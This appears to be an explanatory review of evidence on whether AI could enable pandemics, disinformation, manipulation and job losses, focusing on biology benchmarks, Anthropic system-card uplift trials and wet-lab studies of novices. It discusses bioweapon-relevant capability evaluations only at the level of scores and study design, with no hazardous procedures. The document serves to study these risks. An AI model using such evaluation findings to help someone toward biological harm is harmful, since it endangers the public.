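# The evidence on whether AI could cause pandemics, mass disinformation, manipulation and unemployment

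## How an AI capability could become a large-scale harm, and what counts as evidence

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, learn from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions, write, and carry out tasks on a computer. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, governments, academics and AI companies have asked whether such systems could harm whole societies as well as individual users. Four of the worries are that AI might help someone start a pandemic, flood politics with falsehoods, manipulate adults and children through conversation, and put large numbers of people out of a job.

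Each of these harms would result from a chain of steps, or pathway. A model must have a capability, and people must gain something from it. Some of those people must then act on what they gain, or the capability must affect others. Finally, the effect must grow until it reaches a whole society.

| Pathway | What the model can do | What people gain | What happens next | How it reaches a whole society |
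|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Answer expert questions in biology | Someone with harmful intent gets further than the internet alone would take them | That person attempts an attack and succeeds in practice | The outbreak outruns public health measures |
| Disinformation | Produce convincing text and images at almost no cost | Propagandists make more material, or better material | Audiences see it and believe it | Votes or public trust shift |
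| Manipulation | Hold long, personal conversations | Users get company and advice | Some come to depend on the chatbot or take up false beliefs | Enough people suffer for it to show in a population's health or opinions |
| Unemployment | Do the tasks that make up a job | Employers get the work done for less | They dismiss staff or stop hiring | Lost jobs outnumber new ones across the economy |

A pathway to harm can stop at any of these steps. For example, a chatbot can outscore specialists on an exam without having harmed anyone. A harm counts as a documented effect only when someone has observed and measured it outside an experiment and there is some evidence that AI contributed.

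A pandemic would be a single rare event that does vast damage, whereas disinformation, manipulation and job losses would mostly do harm through small effects on a great many people. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) made a similar distinction between "decisive" risks, which come from one overwhelming event, and "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms build up until they cross a threshold. She was writing about threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, which are far more severe than a bad election or a recession. The division between rare events and widespread small effects is also rough, because a forged video released on the eve of a close vote would be more like a rare event.

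### A rare catastrophe

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, treat risk as the product of three numbers: how often someone starts a chain of events, how likely the chain is to reach its end, and how much damage results if it does. They developed the method on cyberattacks and intend it to work for biological weapons too, but they do not claim that it works for diffuse risks such as labour market disruption.

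The middle number is the one that misleads people. Take a plan with five steps, A to E. Suppose that half of those who attempt A succeed, that half of those who have succeeded at A go on to succeed at B, and so on. The chance of getting through all five is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.031, or 3.1%.

If an AI model raises everyone's chance of success at one step from 50% to 70%, the total rises to 4.4%. If it does the same at all five steps, the total rises to 16.8%, more than five times the starting figure. A modest advantage at every step therefore raises the total far more than the same advantage at one step. A bottleneck limits the gain. If step E succeeds only 1% of the time and AI doesn't help with it, raising the other four steps from 50% to 70% lifts the total only from 0.06% to 0.24%.

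These calculations rest on assumptions that often fail in real cases. Each 50% is a conditional probability, meaning the chance of passing a step for someone who has already passed the earlier ones. Researchers who test each step separately, on fresh volunteers, instead measure the chance of passing it regardless of the earlier steps. The difference can be large. If half of all groups are skilled and pass any step 90% of the time, while the other half pass any step 10% of the time, every step tested alone shows a 50% success rate. Yet 29.5% of groups would pass all five steps, more than nine times the 3.1% found by multiplying the five rates, because 90% of the groups that pass step A are skilled.

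Multiplying the steps' probabilities also assumes that every step is necessary and cannot be bypassed. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes the *Multiple stage fallacy*, in which a forecaster can make almost anything seem very unlikely by listing more and more stages and avoiding high confidence in any of them. The usual example is Nate Silver's list of six hurdles Donald Trump had to clear to win the 2016 Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each implied less than a 2% chance overall. Once he had cleared four, the same method implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets had him at about 75%.

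The 3.1% chance of success is for a single attempt. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 27%, or 84% if each attempt has a 16.8% chance. AI could increase both the number of attempts and their success rate, so Murray and colleagues estimate the chance of success separately from the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes.

### A small effect on a great many people

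In July 2026 OpenAI said that it had more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). A harm that affects 0.1% of a billion people affects a million. In public health this is called Rose's theorem, after the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose. The course notes *Fundamental ideas and basic vocabulary* define it as the principle that many people at small risk may produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk.

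OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that around 0.15% have conversations containing explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so those shares come to at least 560,000 and 1.2 million people respectively.

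Neither figure measures how many people AI has harmed. Among hundreds of millions of people, some will have a mental health crisis in any given week whether or not they have ever used a chatbot. The harm from AI is the excess over what would have happened anyway, and estimating it requires a comparison group, which the raw share doesn't have.

The detector also makes errors, and OpenAI compares the difficulty to screening for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 is ill and a test is right 99% of the time, screening a million people will find 99 of the 100 who are ill but wrongly flag about 10,000 who are well.

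A worrying conversation also doesn't show that the user was harmed. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study from Anthropic and academic partners, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leaves someone with distorted beliefs, or leads them to judge or act against their own values. The most common severe form appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be about 76,000 a day. The researchers measured potential because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next.

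### What each kind of evidence can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI models. It measures what a model can do, which is the start of a pathway to harm. Benchmarks are cheap, and researchers can rerun one as soon as a new model appears, which is why Murray and colleagues built their risk estimates on them. But benchmarks become less informative once the best models approach a perfect score, and they usually leave out the human user. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world.

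To find out how much AI helps people, researchers run randomised controlled trials, in which they randomly assign volunteers to a group that gets AI or a group that does not. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if the trial runs as planned, a difference in results too large to be luck is probably due to the AI. These trials measure uplift, which is how much better people do with AI than with the other resources they would have had, usually the internet. Some organisations use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance, the British government's AI safety institute defines the term in relation to harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next.

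Suppose 100 people attempt a task with AI and 28 succeed, while 20 out of 100 succeed with only the internet. The uplift is 8 percentage points. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, is 28/20, or 1.4. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The ratio doesn't show the starting point, since a rise from 1% to 1.4% also gives 1.4. Another 200 volunteers would produce somewhat different numbers, so researchers report a confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data. Here the 95% interval runs from about 0.85 to 2.3, so AI may have cut the success rate by 15% or more than doubled it. If each group had 1,000 people and the percentages stayed the same, the interval would narrow to between 1.2 and 1.6, which excludes a ratio of 1.

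So a small trial that finds "no significant difference" has not shown that AI has no effect. Many of these trials are small. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies, and the median study discussed in the interviews had 110 participants. The imaginary trial of 200 people was too small to distinguish a factor of 1.4 from no effect, yet that same factor turned 3.1% into 16.8% when it held at all five steps.

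The people whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed also described problems that larger trials would not fix. Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so students or professionals stand in for them. A trial tests one route to a goal, so finding no uplift there does not rule out uplift on other routes. Members of the control group can use a chatbot on their own phones, which makes uplift look smaller than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting benchmark results on chemical and biological risks, lists a related problem, which is that ordinary web search may also expose the control group to AI. Participants know whether they have AI, and their expectations may affect how they perform. One team found that the model it planned to test had begun to refuse more requests. No trial can cover the end of the pandemic pathway, because that would mean releasing a pathogen.

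Observational data, such as employment records, surveys and chat logs, come from outside experiments and can cover whole populations. Their great weakness is confounding. A BMJ primer on epidemiology uses the example of cooks, who have high rates of lung cancer. Frying fumes might be the cause, or cooks may smoke more. Similarly, lonely people may seek out chatbots, and firms that adopt AI may already have been planning to cut staff. In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations*, Rose described a harder case, in which everyone is equally exposed to a cause. Comparing individuals then reveals who is most susceptible, but not the cause. As AI spreads, researchers have fewer unexposed people to use as a comparison.

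AI companies also publish reports of misuse that they have caught on their own services. One well-documented incident shows that a real person tried this, which no trial can show, but not how often people try. A company that looks harder finds more incidents, and it sees little of what people do with models they have downloaded to their own machines. Murray and colleagues judged AI incident reports too scarce for quantitative work. They do use the lack of biological attacks in recent years to set an upper bound on that risk, but such a bound is loose. If the yearly chance of an event is constant, twenty years without it are still consistent, at the 95% level, with a yearly chance as high as 14%. Capable chatbots have existed for only a few years, so the record since they appeared gives an even looser bound.

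When there are few or no past cases to count, researchers rely on expert judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the lack of precedents as its reason for doing so, and notes that American nuclear regulators estimate the risks of power plants in the same way. In Murray and colleagues' procedure, experts estimate alone, discuss their answers, revise them and then combine them. To check their reviewers, the researchers included three false figures in a list of twelve for one cybersecurity specialist to assess, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but cybersecurity has a long record of real attacks to compare estimates against, and there is no such record for AI-assisted pandemics. A forecast shows what informed people believe, and its accuracy can be scored only if the question is eventually resolved.

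### Why trials lag behind the models

Studies often test models that are old by the time the study appears. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026 that evaluated language models. In 68.7% of the 2026 publications, even the newest model tested was at least a year old. Of the 2026 publications whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after that successor. Journal delays explain only part of this. Among journal articles whose newest model had been superseded by publication, and whose history could be traced, 80.6% tested a model that had already been superseded when the journal received the article.

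Randomised trials tend to test older models than most other research does. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, searched 11,628 records of medical research and found 84 such trials. The median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for preprints, which authors post before peer review. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this more to the choice of model than to the time trials take. About 62% of the trials evaluated a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of model families still in development, trials were no further behind than other designs, although this group included only 22 trials.

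Uplift studies also need new volunteers for each new model, and Murray and colleagues write that such evidence "quickly becomes obsolete". If AI helped people in a trial two years ago, a newer model can probably help them at least as much, unless its developer has added safeguards or people can now do better with the internet alone. A finding that AI did not help becomes unreliable sooner, because a later model may help.

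Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people unprotected. Reviews of the evidence also go out of date, and theirs, which came out in February 2026, drew on work published before December 2025.

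## How much AI helps with biology questions and written plans

Biology benchmarks test an AI model's knowledge of laboratory work. A prominent one is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio built with the Center for AI Safety. Its 279 questions, 172 of which need images, cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which assesses a newer AI model, therefore describes the test as a measure of "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

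Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts as correct only if the test-taker marks every true statement and no false ones. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right about one time in 1,000. To set a human baseline, experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and could use any resource except AI or colleagues. They averaged 22%, which is better than it looks because a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If mistakes are independent, someone who judges single statements correctly 74% of the time will get a five-statement question right only 22% of the time.

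When the test came out in 2025, its creators reported that the best AI model outscored 94% of the virologists, even in their own specialities. In spring 2026 Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%, according to its system card, the safety report that Anthropic publishes with each major model. In September Anthropic ran an updated version of the test and got 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 59% for Mythos 5 and 55% for Opus 5. On the old version Opus 5 had beaten Mythos 5 by 59% to 56%, so a gap of three or four points between two models is little evidence that one is better. Where refusals would lower a score, Anthropic tests a version of the model without its safeguards, so the public may get less help from the same model.

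### Novices with a chatbot

A model's own score doesn't show how much a person gains from using it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured that gain in 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. The study used eight sets of computer-based tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one longer task each, and the researchers assigned them either to AI or to the internet alone. Participants with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

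Novices answered about 5% of questions correctly with the internet alone and over 17% with AI, a share about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure compares odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones. Even the bottom of the interval is a large effect, although the novices with AI still got more than four answers in five wrong.

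AI helped on seven of the eight task sets. On the eighth, a long virology task, the novices with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups had received the key published paper, which left less for the AI to find, and the researchers had accidentally omitted part of the instructions.

The novices with AI also beat the experts' average on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. For example, they scored 41% against the experts' 31% on a test about human pathogens, though the experts scored higher in molecular biology, by 33% to 25%. But the experts had worked without AI and under time limits, whereas the novices had ample time, so the result doesn't show that a novice with a chatbot is as capable as a virologist. A virologist with a chatbot might have scored higher than either.

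The VCT scores from Zhang and colleagues and from Anthropic's system cards line up as follows:

| Who answered | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet alone | 5% |
| Experts with the internet alone | 22% |
| Novices with AI models of mid-2025 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 alone (updated version of the test) | 58% |

The models in the last two rows are newer than those the novices used, so the table overstates how much a human user holds a model back. Zhang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by also testing models from the same period without a human user. On most task sets, the best of these models scored higher than the novices who had AI help. It scored 49% to their 25% in molecular biology, and 61% to their 42% on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research.

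Those novices could have nearly doubled their molecular biology score by copying one model's answers, if they had known which model. They matched the average model on the human pathogens test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, they scored 28% and the best model scored 21%. That exception is doubtful because a few participants had found questions from this exam posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

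Adding a person may have lowered the score because novices who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one will sometimes reject the right one. Of the participants with AI, 83% tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the AI tended to do better. So the trial probably understates how much the same models could have helped a more practised user, or one who handed over the whole question.

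However, people who defer to AI can be confidently wrong. When participants with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for equally confident participants without AI. A confident mistake loses one mark on a test, but it can ruin a plan in which every step has to work. Copying the AI's answers also stops helping once the task involves physical work.

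About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. This may be partly because tests such as the VCT avoid the most hazardous material, which developers most want to block.

### Plans that experts graded

In other trials, people write a whole plan or laboratory protocol and experts grade it. The first large ones found little benefit from AI. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, 2024) compared plans people wrote with and without a chatbot. One of the two models tested slightly raised the scores and the other slightly lowered them, but neither difference was statistically significant. Some participants also struggled to get past the models' refusals. The same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale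 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies were too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and the models they tested are now several generations old.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers in July 2025 and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan, which the consultancy Deloitte graded. According to Zhang and colleagues, the uplift in Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

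The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two further trials. In the first, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or biodefence, to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task that researchers had already published. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also did the task five times on its own. Graders checked all 33 protocols for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail.

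The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than those with only the internet. They averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview working without a biologist averaged 4.0. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. Anthropic had planned to treat an average below 1.8 as notable.

A single critical failure is enough to make a plan fail, so an average of 4.3 failures out of 18 does not mean that a plan is three-quarters finished. The trend across models is also less clear than the drop from 6.6 to 4.3 suggests. In an earlier trial, people using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than those using its successor, although they had four days to fit in their 16 hours of work and the later groups had three. With about ten people in a group, differences of this size may be chance.

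In the second, more open-ended trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans for a biological catastrophe. Outside experts judged that no plan was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. They thought the results were in line with those of earlier models. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of each plan came from the model. Anthropic also measures how much a model helps by comparing it with the tools available in 2023, a lower baseline than a 2026 search engine with built-in AI.

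Specialists got further. Anthropic had more than a dozen experts work through scenarios with Mythos Preview, and most arrived at a plan that they judged to have only narrow gaps, though closing those gaps still required substantial outside expertise. Their median rating of the model's help was 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. No one gave it a 4, which would have meant its insights were comparable to a world-leading expert's.

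Results with later models have been only a little different. In June 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 to five teams of three, each with a biologist, a specialist in operations and a skilled user of AI. Every plan again had critical gaps. A harmless exercise on protecting crops from disease gave stronger evidence that AI helps. Two of three teams led by general microbiologists outscored all three teams led by plant disease specialists, which suggested that the model had made up for the missing expertise. Each team did the work in 16 hours, and graders estimated that it would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

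When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 in September, the specialists came out slightly ahead, though graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the others'. Each exercise had only five or six teams, too few to conclude much from the change in ranking. Every team had the model, so the 72.5 days is the graders' guess, not a comparison with people who worked without it.

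Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, found only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 and several of the same weaknesses. Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the new model's system card as reporting that no team's work had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

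Reviewers have made much the same complaints across these system cards. The models summarise published research very well, but they present optimistic plans too confidently and rarely have new ideas. With Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. This may be why non-specialists' plans keep failing even though the models themselves score highly on tests.

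### Whether the tests measure risk

Anthropic designed these trials, paid for them and chose what to publish. But the main objection, which also applies to independent research, is that answering questions and writing plans are a long way from causing harm. That gap is the main theme of a review by Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence. The review draws on hundreds of papers, and Turner introduces it in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026).

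Anthropic concedes much of this. In the Mythos Preview card, it says that hands-on laboratory skill, the difficulty of acquiring materials and other practical constraints separate measured uplift from real-world risk, and that they remain hard to quantify. It adds that even with a perfect protocol, there would be a significant gap between writing it and carrying it out. A laboratory trial by the non-profit Active Site supports the objection, as it found no significant benefit on its main measure.

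Some of the tests may also be poor measures of knowledge. Mythos 5 scored lower than its predecessor on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic attributed one of the lower scores to the newer model's shorter answers, which leave out details that earn marks. The company plans to retire another of its automated tests because the scoring may pass designs that would not work and reject some that would.

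The usual reply is that the tests give early warning. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reported "early warning" signs of rapid progress in models that, in the company's view, did not yet pose a substantially elevated risk to national security. A low score is reassuring because someone who relies on AI for expertise can't get far with a model that lacks it. A high score shows only that one obstacle has become smaller. Gaining knowledge is also an early step towards a biological attack, so scores can rise years before anyone is harmed, which leaves time to add safeguards.

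This argument works well for tests that models still fail, but no longer for the VCT, on which the best models have more than doubled the experts' average. The VCT results were a warning in 2025, and further gains would add little to it. Anthropic acknowledged a wider version of the problem with Mythos Preview, which reached the top of many of the company's most objective tests, so Anthropic had to rely more on judgement.

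The graded plans keep failing, so there could still be a warning before one succeeds. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 has not reached the company's higher risk threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons. But he wants to know what result would have led Anthropic to the opposite conclusion, and he is not convinced that small, steady improvements on these tests would reveal a sudden jump before it happened.

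Tests can also understate what a model can do. Anthropic compares its models with skilled professionals on a computational biology task. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the professionals had two to ten times the model's resources. It also criticizes Anthropic for introducing no new automated tests for its higher threshold since at least late May 2026, though the company released several more capable models in that time.

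## How much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory

Written tests don't measure whether someone can carry out a good plan in a laboratory, where they have to work unfamiliar equipment, notice when something has gone wrong and try again. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into writing. To see whether AI can make up for a lack of it, researchers have to watch people work in a wet lab, where they handle biological materials. Few studies have done this, and most of them have been very small or very short.

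*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial, which the research non-profit Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so not all of them were beginners in biology.

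The participants worked alone in the laboratory on five tasks, four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. Three of these, the core tasks, represented the main stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and can't reproduce by itself. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and they could try as often as they liked.

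The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers add to block dangerous requests, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain a poor result. The other 76 people had only the internet, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked. Four of them said they had occasionally used AI to study, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

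Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who scored their work did not. Two couriers, who had no part in the scoring, collected samples under code names and shuffled the two groups' samples together. Hong and colleagues had registered their main outcome before the trial began, which was whether a person completed all three core tasks. They lowered the pass mark for one core task after the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies. Hong and colleagues consulted the funders on the design but gave them no authority over it.

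AI made no clear difference to the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set, and so did five of the 76 without it. The separate tasks, for which Active Site gives rates in its own summary, leaned slightly towards AI:

| Task | Completed with AI | Completed with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up exercise | 82% | 78% |
| Basic core task | 69% | 55% |
| Core task that begins with work on a computer | 16% | 18% |
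| Final core task | 18% | 12% |
| Follow-up measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks (the registered outcome) | 5% | 7% |

The largest gap was on the basic core task, which 68.8% of beginners with AI completed, compared with 55.3% of those without it (P = 0.059). If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test; a two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that AI makes people worse, would give a figure about twice as high.

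Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap on this task was wider, at 80% with AI against 63% without, and statistically significant. But that comparison leaves out everyone who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and people may have left the two groups for different reasons. People with AI also finished the basic task about six days sooner on average, and in fewer attempts.

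### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed the core set, four with AI and five without, so a little luck could have changed the result. If two more people had succeeded with AI and two fewer without it, AI would have appeared to double the success rate. The actual counts give a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI cutting beginners' chances of success by about three-quarters, leaving them unchanged or more than doubling them.

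When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core set without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that 150 participants would probably have been enough to detect. Far fewer people succeeded, and the researchers calculate that at the observed success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require roughly 250 to 300 people in each group.

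The trial is evidence against very large effects. The top of the interval corresponds to about 17% of beginners completing the core set with AI, below the 40% that the researchers had planned for. The result surprised many of the experts who had made forecasts.

Multiplying the success rates for the separate tasks does not give a more precise answer, because skill carries over from one task to another and the final task was open only to those who had passed the basic one. For the three core tasks, multiplying gives 2.0% with AI and 1.2% without it, but the actual rates of completing all three were 5.2% and 6.6%. Multiplying also gets the direction of the difference wrong, although with so few successes the observed direction may be due to chance.

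Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes the possibility of no effect, though the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. For the core tasks alone, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Pooling adds information because most people passed the easier tasks, which gives many more successes to compare. But the pooled estimate measures success at separate tasks, and someone can do a bit better at those and still not complete the set.

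The pooled estimate deserves less weight mainly because the researchers decided to use it after the trial, since so few people had finished. Researchers who have seen their results can usually find several reasonable ways to analyse them, and some will look more favourable by chance. Registering an outcome in advance removes that freedom. Hong and colleagues disclosed that the analysis was after the fact, and other versions of their model gave similar pooled estimates. This makes it less likely that they happened on a flattering model, but they still made the decision to pool late. A 1.4-fold benefit is a reasonable hypothesis for the next trial to test.

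People with AI also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of them (Active Site's summary counts 16 out of 17). This is weaker evidence than it sounds because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so a lead at the first step carries through to the rest. When the researchers instead compared how far each person got, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

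This progress could matter, because people who get further in eight weeks might finish if they had longer. But an unfinished task is still a failure, and the AI group fell behind on only one step, the last step of the task that begins on a computer.

### A pilot at Los Alamos, and results that remain unpublished

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none of whom had worked in a wet lab. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet. They attempted a common three-day laboratory procedure. Three of the five with AI completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without.

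If four of the ten participants would have succeeded in either group, chance would put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five people in the AI group had succeeded. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that three of the five in the other group had succeeded, but their account of the individual attempts adds up to two. Staff also helped people who got stuck, so the results don't show what participants could have done alone.

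The researchers' observations are more useful than their counts. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and audio kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down. *Press the Red Button, Dave*, a commentary on the pilot, points out that a confidently wrong answer in a laboratory can waste hours and tempt people to improvise unsafely.

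Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should focus on how AI helps or hinders people rather than on reaching statistical significance. Close observation can reveal faults that don't show up in a success rate, but it can't show whether people with AI succeed more often, which anyone estimating a risk needs to know. Their advice to choose tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI is easier to accept, since there is little room for improvement if most people succeed anyway. Active Site's core set of tasks met that condition, but hardly anyone completed it with AI either.

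The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also run laboratory studies, but has published little about them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol when they used AI instead of the internet alone. This figure measures protocol writing, and AISI checked only a selection of the protocols in a laboratory, although Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes the result as something AISI tested in a real wet lab.

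Transformer also quotes AISI as finding that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Without a comparison group, that does not show that AI helped them, because some people succeed without it. Five of Active Site's participants completed all the core tasks with no AI.

The AI developer Reflection says in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, that it is in the early stages of wet-lab trials. The human trial it has reported so far involved only written plans and compared Reflection's model with a rival model, not with the internet.

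### The dispute over why AI did not help more

Novices in the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues answered over three times as many questions correctly with AI models from the same period as those in Active Site's trial. One explanation for the contrast is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't easily pass on. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentors, not from text. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares the two trials and concludes that the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones.

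Some of what Active Site's participants reported fits this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Heavier users of AI weren't clearly more successful at the basic task, although the data are too limited to rule out a sizeable benefit.

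The result on the basic task is evidence against the explanation. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be hard because people traditionally learn such work from a mentor, but 55% of the people who had only the internet completed it within eight weeks without a teacher.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue from their experience as scientists at SecureBio that people use the term "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but say that some dangerous work does not require it.

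Jia and colleagues argue that basic skills are within reach, noting that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 and that 7,500 students a year enter a competition in engineering biology. These examples are less persuasive than the basic task, because most of those students had the teachers and years of practice that Olvera says beginners need. The trial's participants had neither, and only about 6% completed the full set of tasks.

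In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND offered a different explanation, that the models' advice had often been bad. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They began with the core task that starts on a computer, where participants had to make a choice before the hands-on part. A wrong choice made success impossible.

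Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people with AI had used in their last attempt and found that only 29 had reached the hands-on stage with a choice that could work. Of these, 12 (41%) completed the task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, including many who had asked for wrong items along with the right ones. That put the completion rate at 21%, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

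The 77 people in the AI group therefore divide as follows:

| What happened in this task | People with AI |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Made a choice that could not work | 31 |
| Made a workable choice but did not complete the task | 17 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

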